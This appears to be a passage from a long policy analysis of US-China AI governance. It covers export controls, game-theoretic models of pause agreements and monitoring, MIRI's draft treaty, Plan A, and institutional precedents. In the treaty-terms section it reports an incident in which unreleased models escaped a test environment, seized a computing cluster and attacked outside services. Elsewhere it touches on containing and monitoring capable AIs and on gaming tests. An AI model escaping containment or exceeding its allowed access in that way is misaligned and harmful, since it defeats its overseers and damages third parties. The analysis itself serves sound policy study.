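The United States has tried to slow the follower's own research by restricting its access to chips. Chinese companies could get around limits on shipments by renting chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, says the rule brings the limits on remote access closer to those on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

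Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will use advanced AI chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. To stop chips from being diverted, the rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

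In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the 12-month catch-up time, and cutting its research speed by a quarter adds 1.5. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, so better security against theft and distillation could delay the follower more than tighter chip controls. Gan doesn't estimate what any of these measures would cost or whether governments could carry them out. The figures also leave out how much controls could widen the lead itself if they lasted for years before a halt.

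### Slowing down at home alone

A country that slows down alone can make the world less safe, even if its own AI becomes safer. Gan's calibration again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario of an 18-month race through a critical period. In it, the follower is less careful than the leader and learns about safety half as fast.

The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe when only the leader changes its behaviour. The middle column gives that chance if the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI for defence. The last column gives it if the other country carries on until it finishes too.

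| Leader's policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pause for 12 months and use the computing power for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spend 5% of computing power on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
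| Slow down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Of the last two policies, a risk ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and using older models lowers it to 68%. But both slow the leader most near the end of the period, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up using its own, less safe systems. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

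In this model, a leader acting alone does better if it slows down early or evenly and uses the time for safety research. The benefit depends heavily on whether finishing first ends the danger. If it doesn't, even the best policy in the table leaves an 86% chance of catastrophe.

### Why a joint pause has a clock

In a joint pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the first country to finish ends the danger, a 12-month joint pause lowers the risk to 27%, only slightly below the 29% for a pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can last longer without letting the follower overtake. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3%. If both countries' programmes run to completion, however, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

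Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts to cheat two years into the pause therefore has the same AI as when the pause began, but can do research four times as fast.

This shortens the response window, the time a country has to act after a rival begins a breakout and before the result is decisive. Here the window closes when the follower reaches the leader's frozen level. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause and 8.61 months a year later. An inspection system that took ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at first but too slow after a year, even though neither country's visible capability had changed.

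### The critical window

Gan uses a small game to find out when the window becomes too short for an agreement. Each country values survival at 1 and complete control over the future at 4, and expects half of that control under an agreement or in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting costs of 0.2 for pausing and 0.8 for advancing, one country's payoffs are:

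| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and let w be the response window in months. A cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability exp(−mw). If caught in time, it ends up in an open race worth 1.0, and otherwise it gets 3.2. Cheating is no better than cooperating if

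1.0 + 2.2 × exp(−mw) ≤ 2.5, or equivalently mw ≥ 0.383.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by only 1.5. Neither country will accept a level above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window, 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

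| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. Even before then, the agreement might not hold, because racing is also an equilibrium.

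The minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating still leaves a breakout with a 68% chance of escaping detection in time. A country would not gain on average by cheating, but a government that feared even one successful breakout would want a much better chance of catching it. Reducing the chance of escape to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

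Changing the terms or the cost of the agreement moves the date:

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never supportable |

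Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk makes cooperation more valuable, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring. The countries must verify the safety research as well as the pause, but the extra cost could be small if the same inspections cover both.

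The 31.8-month figure is close to the end of the planned 36-month pause, when a cheater would have too little time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a five-year pause, which would need considerably better terms than the baseline example.

### Rivals closer in strength

A follower that depends less on copying catches up faster, because its own research doesn't fade as the gap closes. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and varies the strength of its research compared with the leader's at the same capability:

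| Follower's own research speed | Window at the start (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of the leader's (baseline) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 100%, with no diffusion | 4.4 | Never supportable |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible at the start, since the catch-up time needed would then be 3.45 months.

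The baseline follower looks weak compared with China. It does research only as fast as a country with 1.7% of the leader's computing power could, whereas Parrack's nine-to-one ratio gives China about 11%. If quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, China's own research would run at about a third of the American pace. Cooperation would then end between months 2.5 and 8, or sooner using Parrack's comparison of individual labs. These estimates assume that both countries use computing power equally well, but they suggest that 18.9 months is optimistic for the United States and China.

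If two rivals have equal capability, any secret progress immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. Whether an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, an agreement is never supportable if a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is decisive. If a decisive lead requires 12 months of such progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

### Which assumptions matter most

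Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Of the inputs that Gan varies one at a time in a supplement, the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power affect the dates most. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9. An agreement that also limited new chips could slow this growth. Doubling the length of the critical period from 18 to 36 months barely changes the date.

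How long cooperation lasts also depends heavily on how much danger the governments expect. The game's risks are milder than those in the AI Futures Project scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With the scenario's risks, the leader's threat to respond by restarting the race wouldn't be credible at first, because the race would probably end in disaster and the leader would rather keep waiting. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the leader's full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that neither country will pay for enough monitoring after month 0.1.

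Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the leader's frozen level. Yet in the calibration, a leader that ignored cheating for the whole 36-month pause could restart and still finish first, at month 39.6. The short window matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it to launch a cyberattack. The leader might also cheat. Gan fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months, but if that time also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

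### How a lead affects the bargain

A larger lead gives the leader more time to detect a breakout, which supports part of Anthropic's case. But it may make the follower less willing to comply. If the leader expects 55% of control over the future instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9. Gan doesn't connect the size of a lead to these shares, so we can't tell from the model which effect would be stronger.

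Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal in which it gives up throttling in exchange for pacing. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) likewise argues that an American slowdown requires serious work on Chinese restraint. If they are right, export controls may be most useful in bargaining, and the United States would have to offer China more than a promise to keep the gap where it is. In Gan's example, if the follower expects 55% of control instead of 50%, cooperation can last until month 25.7, about as long as with matched safety research.

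## Choosing what to agree on

Two governments that want to slow the race still have to decide what each will do differently. The options range from a phone call after an accident to a halt that lasts for decades. Mild terms are easy to accept but don't stop the race. Stronger terms reduce the danger more, but they make cheating more rewarding, because a party that secretly continues gains an advantage over a rival that has stopped.

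### A ladder of terms

| Term | What it would achieve | What each side gives up | How cheating would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident warnings** | Others can contain a dangerous system, and are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Some secrecy | Hiding an accident protects a developer's reputation and conceals what its models can do |
| **Shared safety research** | Both sides' systems become safer | Some know-how and researchers' time | A side takes its rival's results and holds back its own |
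| **Common tests** | Both sides see the same evidence of danger | Some control over how others judge its models | A developer trains its model to pass, or submits a weaker one |
| **Release conditions** | Models that fail a test don't reach the public, including terrorists | Sales while a model waits | An early release wins customers |
| **Limits on AI-driven AI research** | People have more time to check each new generation of AI | Speed at the frontier | Each secret advance speeds up the next |
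| **Caps on training** | New models stay below a chosen size | More capable new models | A hidden training run produces a model that nobody else may build |
| **Full halt** | Safety research has time to catch up | The benefits of better AI, and much of the value of a lead | The cheat is the only one still advancing |

Warning another government about an AI incident takes little effort and can matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. If the models had attacked a Chinese service, officials in Beijing could have mistaken the attack for an American operation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025)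 suggests that governments agree on what counts as an "AI incident", which incidents to report and whom to tell. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in 2026.

Release conditions don't stop a company from using its strongest model internally. IFP warns that a growing gap in capability between internal and public models could concentrate power in the leading company. A strict rule on release might widen that gap if no rule covers internal use.

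Limits on AI-driven AI research would address internal use. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. IFP responded by proposing "if-then" rules. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. If a developer passed that level, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety work or to new applications of existing AI. People who doubt that automation will go that far could accept such a rule, since they expect it never to apply. Amodei has proposed similar speed limits for companies.

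### Safety research that rivals can share

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues look for areas of AI safety with the same properties. They ask whether cooperation in each area would

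- advance the most dangerous AI capabilities worldwide
- help a rival's capabilities more than one's own
- expose other sensitive information
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

They apply these four questions to four areas:

| Area | Main risks | Ways to reduce them | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Partners may learn how each other's chips and data centres work, or plant a backdoor that lets them fake compliance | Develop the methods openly and reward people who find flaws | Well suited |
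| **Protocols and best practices** | States may push standards that favour their own companies | Write down what everyone already knows, and avoid military topics | Well suited |
| **Shared infrastructure** | Partners could use the software or computing power to build stronger AI | Start with general software for running tests | Harder |
| **Evaluations** | Tests of cyber or weapons skills can reveal secrets, and good testing methods can improve a model | Test for false or biased answers instead | Harder |

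A government that shares its evaluation methods can also share ways to make models more capable, a risk that is easy to overlook. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get its best performance out of it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

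Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by reasoning and did not try to measure the risks or compare the benefits. They also leave out research on giving models the right goals, which may be the hardest kind to share. Their example of a safety technique that improves performance is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Verification research makes caps and halts more practical, so it could be worth sharing even if it made no model safer.

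Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. From 2017 to at least 2022, researchers in China co-authored American AI safety papers more often than researchers in any other foreign country.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence with today's methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

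The draft limits training by the number of basic arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP:

| Kind of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance, and it may use only methods on an agreed list |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Not allowed, except for approved uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
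| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Not allowed |

The upper limit is about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed that upper limit by mid-2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit.

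A limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit four years from now would be as capable as one that takes 81 times as much computing to train today. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall over those four years to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, close to the level below which developers can train without asking permission.

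The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Applied work such as drug discovery could continue. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the draft and the hardest to drop, because without them the training limits would last only a few years.

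The United States and China would form an executive council, which could add other members. Every council decision would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

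The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had

- solved alignment problems successfully for years
- reached a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence
- developed strong controls on misuse
- set up a cautious development project under global monitoring.

Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by refusing to agree that these conditions had been met.

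In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of better AI, governments might abuse their new powers, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They also accept that neither government was worried enough to sign.

The draft may also have weakened with time. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because after that governments would have to monitor how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. By 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic's models had significantly outperformed people given the same time limit on a task that involved speeding up AI training. A halt that began now would probably need the more intrusive controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

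### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slowdown with a planned end. It is a fictional history of the years to 2040 in which the American government makes good choices and other countries follow their own interests. Its authors call it Plan A because it is what they recommend, and they don't present it as a forecast. The main dates are:

- **Late 2020s:** The United States and China agree to track AI chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect.
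- **About 2030:** They pause improvements in AI software, while computing power keeps growing. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived this year.
- **Early 2030s:** They let AI become more capable under a shared ceiling, which rises for both countries at the same time and rate.
- **Mid-2030s:** They pause again when AI matches the most brilliant people, and use it to work on alignment.
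- **About 2040:** Once they are confident that alignment is solved, they allow superintelligence.

Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the aim of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

Plan A rejects a much longer delay on the expectation that the agreement will eventually fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it. Plan A also assumes that each country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI easier to build in secret.

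Plan A and MIRI's draft disagree most about whether it is safe to use very capable AI to make AI safe. Plan A would keep such systems in data centres with connections too slow for them to copy themselves out, and have AIs from other companies watch them. Scher and colleagues accept that AI might solve alignment this way, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems might not be good enough at the research and more capable ones would be harder to control. The Plan A team is not sure either. Plan A includes a much longer halt, Plan S, as an alternative, and one co-author commented that it "might even be better than Plan A". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, the team sees a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Kokotajlo put the chance of total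 catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* identifies a serious weakness in the plan. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so AI could improve far faster if the deal collapsed. If quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, as Gan assumes, research after a collapse would be about 10 times as fast in 2033, and 100 times as fast in 2040, as it would be without this growth. Capping computing power would make the plan less attractive, because the extra computing power makes possible much of the plan's economic growth and safety research.

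### What starts restraint, what ends it and who decides

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | IFP's if-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers restraint** | The agreement takes effect, whatever AI can do by then | Both governments fear runaway AI progress | Automated AI research passes a danger level set in advance |
| **What it limits** | Size of training runs, and some research | Capability of AI systems, and software progress | Specific kinds of automated research |
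| **What lifts it** | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse | Joint decisions to raise the ceiling, then confidence in alignment | Safety work that makes the research less dangerous |
| **Who decides** | The United States and China, each with a veto | The United States and China together | American officials, using guidelines developed jointly with China |

Inspectors can check a limit on training by counting the operations a model uses as it trains, but that count becomes a weaker indicator of danger each year. A limit on capability addresses the danger directly, but as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer might discover only after building a system that it had exceeded the limit. Negotiators could combine the two by setting a training limit and adjusting it as test results come in.

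Plan A gives the weakest answer to the question of who decides. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would make computing power visible, but has no procedure for making decisions. This would matter at every review of the ceiling, because a ceiling that stayed in place until both sides agreed to raise it would favour the more cautious government, while one that rose unless both agreed to stop it would favour the more impatient one. MIRI's draft favours caution, since its halt continues whenever the two sides disagree.

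### The distribution problem

Governments can all prefer a deal to a race and still fail to reach one, because each wants different terms and hopes the others will give in. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon argued that states have to solve this distribution problem before they have anything to enforce. When states expect to keep dealing with each other far into the future, agreements are easier to enforce, but states also bargain harder because they will have to live with the terms for longer. Fearon thought this could help explain long standoffs over trade and arms control.

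The terms are hardest to settle when one side is ahead. If the United States and China both froze their computing power, or each cut it by half, the United States would keep the nine-to-one advantage that Parrack reports. If both had to stay at China's current level, the United States would lose eight-ninths of its computing power and China would lose nothing. All three rules would limit AI, and each could seem fair to the side that proposed it.

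Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, since it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The negotiators also had to agree on the ratio between the fleets. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage of capital ships and accepted 60% on the condition that the United States and Britain would not strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

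Plan A tends to favor the follower. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept the plan because it is losing the race and an "enforced tie" would be an improvement. By the same reasoning, American leaders have a motive to refuse, or to hold out for something in return.

### An illustration of bargaining

These invented numbers illustrate Fearon's argument. A leader and a follower are considering two deals. A freeze that preserves the lead is worth 6 a year to the leader and 4 to the follower. A common ceiling that lets the follower catch up is worth 4 to the leader and 6 to the follower. Until one side gives in, they race, which is worth 0 to both.

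Let r be the yearly rate at which they discount the future, which is lower for patient governments. A side that holds out loses the 4 a year it could have by giving in. If its rival gives in first, it gains 2 a year from then on, which is worth 2/r. Holding out and giving in are equally attractive if the rival gives in at a yearly rate of

4 ÷ (2/r) = 2r.

If both sides behave this way, one or the other gives in at a rate of 4r, so the average delay is 1/(4r) years.

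After they reach a deal, either side could cheat for a year before the other noticed. Cheating is worth 20 a year while it lasts, after which both race forever. The side with the worse terms has the stronger reason to cheat:

| Discount rate (r) | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Does the deal hold? | Average delay in reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.3 | 17.3 | No | No deal worth making |
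| 20% | 20.0 | 18.1 | Yes | 1.25 years |
| 10% | 40.0 | 19.0 | Yes | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 80.0 | 19.5 | Yes | 5 years |

More patient governments would reach a more durable agreement, but they would also race for longer before signing it. They would delay because neither side knows when the other will give in. If one side could convince the other that it would never give in, the other would accept its terms at once, so both have a reason to seem stubborn. In a race that is growing more dangerous, they might settle sooner if they first signed a short-term agreement and promised to renegotiate, because less would depend on the first terms.

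### Sharing benefits as payment

A payment can close the gap between the two deals. If the two sides choose the freeze and the leader gives the follower benefits worth 1 a year, each gets 5. The common ceiling with an equal payment from the follower to the leader would also give each of them 5, so neither gains by holding out. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of only 0.5 would cut the average delay from 2.5 years to about 1.1.

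The payment also makes the deal easier to enforce. At a discount rate of 25%, complying on the worse terms is worth 16 and cheating is worth 17.7, so the deal would collapse without the payment. With the full payment, complying is worth 20 and the deal holds.

Plan A offers other countries data centres on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth AI creates, in return for following the rules. Sharing also matters between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If the two economies started at the same size, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years. Both countries would be vastly richer, but China might reasonably fear for its security.

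A promise to share later raises the commitment problem described earlier. Sharing regularly from the start is more credible and gives each side something to lose by cheating. What the leader provides also matters, because it can cut off access to its AI models if the follower cheats but can't easily take back chips it has sold. Under MIRI's draft, chip sales between members would normally be approved, because chips last only a few years and would be monitored. Sales of chipmaking machines would require the council's consensus, since a country could use them to make its own chips and then leave the agreement.

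## Choosing the members and the institution

An agreement to limit frontier AI has to include the countries that could break it, which in 2026 were mainly the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A deal between the two would therefore cover roughly 90% of that computing power. The remaining 10% or so would matter more as training methods improved, and developers might move to countries outside the deal. Negotiators can also consider a club of selected states or a body open to all.

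### Two, a few or everyone

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal assume that states design institutions to solve particular problems. They offer conjectures about five features:

| Feature | What they expect | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Narrower when cheating is tempting, wider when states disagree about who should gain | Few members for limits on training, more for sharing benefits |
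| **Scope** | Wider when there are many parties, or when cheating or the division of gains is a serious problem | Put chips and safety in the same deal, so that each side has something to trade |
| **Centralisation** | Greater when states can't see what others are doing | A joint inspectorate |
| **Control** | Fewer vetoes as numbers grow, and more say for those who contribute most | Vetoes for Washington and Beijing, but not for 50 others |
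| **Flexibility** | Greater when the future is uncertain, smaller when there are many parties | Regular reviews, which are easier with two members |

The membership conjectures conflict for AI, because the temptation to cheat would favor a small group, while the disagreement between the United States and China over who should gain favors a larger one. One possible answer is two tiers, in which the two countries agree on limits and a larger group supports those limits.

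Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, prefer a club: an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to get government contracts and avoid losing markets. The cartel would ease the security dilemma by making military preparations easier to identify, but it would not slow the race.

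### Treaties that enforce themselves

Since the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett has studied which treaties can survive when nobody can force a country to stay. A simple version of his argument, with invented numbers, has 20 identical countries. When a country restrains itself, it loses 2.5, and every country, including itself, gains 1.

No country holds back alone, since it would give up 2.5 to gain 1. Three countries can hold back together, because each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop, so the one that left would end up with 0. But a fourth country has no reason to join. It already gets 3 without holding back, and by joining it would give up 2.5 for an extra benefit of 1.

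The treaty therefore stays at three members, although each of the 20 countries would get 17.5 if they all held back. If each country instead had to give up 17.5 to hold back, 18 would sign, but each signatory would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that treaties of this kind attract many members only when they achieve little.

Trade measures can change this. Suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each country in such a pair loses 0.2. A country then gains by joining once at least 14 others have joined. With all 20 in, a country that left would save 1.5 and lose 3.8 in trade. The game now resembles a stag hunt, and the treaty can protect the first countries to join by taking effect only after 15 have ratified it.

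### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members agreed to stop trading these chemicals with non-members, and later to stop importing some products that contained them. It took effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

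Members could still trade with a non-member that proved it was meeting the limits, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct as well as its membership. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help with the costs. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol.

Barrett considers the trade measures essential, but cutting CFCs was also unusually cheap. American officials estimated in 1987 that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted. A leading AI power has no comparable reason to slow down alone.

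### Could chips play the same part?

Chips have one advantage over CFCs as a source of pressure. Dozens of countries want advanced chips, but production depends on a few suppliers. If those suppliers cooperated, they could refuse to equip any data centre not covered by an agreement. That would give a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which can't make the chips for its own data centres, a strong incentive to join.

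The threat is much weaker against China, because the United States already denies it the most advanced chips and has less left to withhold. Each year of controls also gives Chinese firms more reason to develop their own chips. The incentive for China would have to be a reward. Salib, for example, proposes easing controls in return for pacing. Washington would also need to tie its controls to what China does, since China has no reason to change if it expects the controls to continue regardless.

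Chips could therefore help keep third countries in an agreement that the two leaders had already reached, but they are unlikely to bring China into one it dislikes.

### Four kinds of institution

Most proposals for an AI institution copy one that already exists:

| Proposal | Model | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectorate** | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspect data centres and report breaches | The most powerful states have the most to hide |
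| **Certification of countries** | Aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies | Check that each country regulates its own developers properly | Members must be willing to shut out a country that fails |
| **Scientific panel** | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Give governments a shared assessment of the risks | It can't make anyone act on its findings |
| **Joint project** | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Build or study advanced AI together | Rivals must pool their most valuable technology |

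OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. States without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections as part of a bargain that also gives them help with civilian nuclear power, but the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't have to accept the same inspections. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would have to begin with the strongest states, because they are at the frontier of AI. The IAEA, founded in 1957, also took time to become effective. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors.

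Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed the second model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set standards and certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The Montreal Protocol has similar penalties.

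Certification is less intrusive than inspection, because foreign officials would examine a country's regulators and could mostly stay out of its laboratories. It suits countries that host data centres or have a few developers. It would work less well on the United States or China, since few countries could realistically shut out either. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could continue a dangerous project by moving it to the armed forces.

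In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe two kinds of joint project. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop advanced systems and spread access to them, while an "AI Safety Project" would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety work. Ho and colleagues warn that the collaborative could spread dangerous technology and that the safety project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. The safety project is easier to start because a government can join it without giving up its own programme.

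### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious attempt at international ownership of a dangerous technology. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mining onward. Any national work at those stages would be illegal, so inspectors who found some would not have to judge whether it was peaceful.

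The two sides disagreed about who should give up what first. The United States proposed to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors much earlier. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy all atomic bombs before settling the details of inspection. Each side was asking the other to trust a promise about a later stage, which is a commitment problem.

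They also disagreed about voting. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN and expected a majority friendly to Washington to run the authority. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

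Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it, and probably wanted a bomb whatever the UN offered. Still, a joint AI project would raise the same two problems. The leader would have to share its models before it could be sure its rival had no secret project, and the rival would have to open its data centres before it received much in return. Unlike Baruch's plan, MIRI's draft treaty includes vetoes, which protect China from an American majority but would also let either China or the United States block action against itself.

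### What existed by December 2026

By late 2026, governments had created several AI forums and organisations. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses the treaty for China's new organisation. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) follows the growth of the American-led group.

| | Members | Powers | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits, 2023–2026** | Governments the host invites, including the United States and China | None | Voluntary declarations |
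| **Network of AI safety institutes** | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China | None over developers | Joint tests of AI models |
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts | Reports on evidence | A first report, in July 2026 |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All 193 UN members | Discussion only | One session, with a second due in May 2027 |
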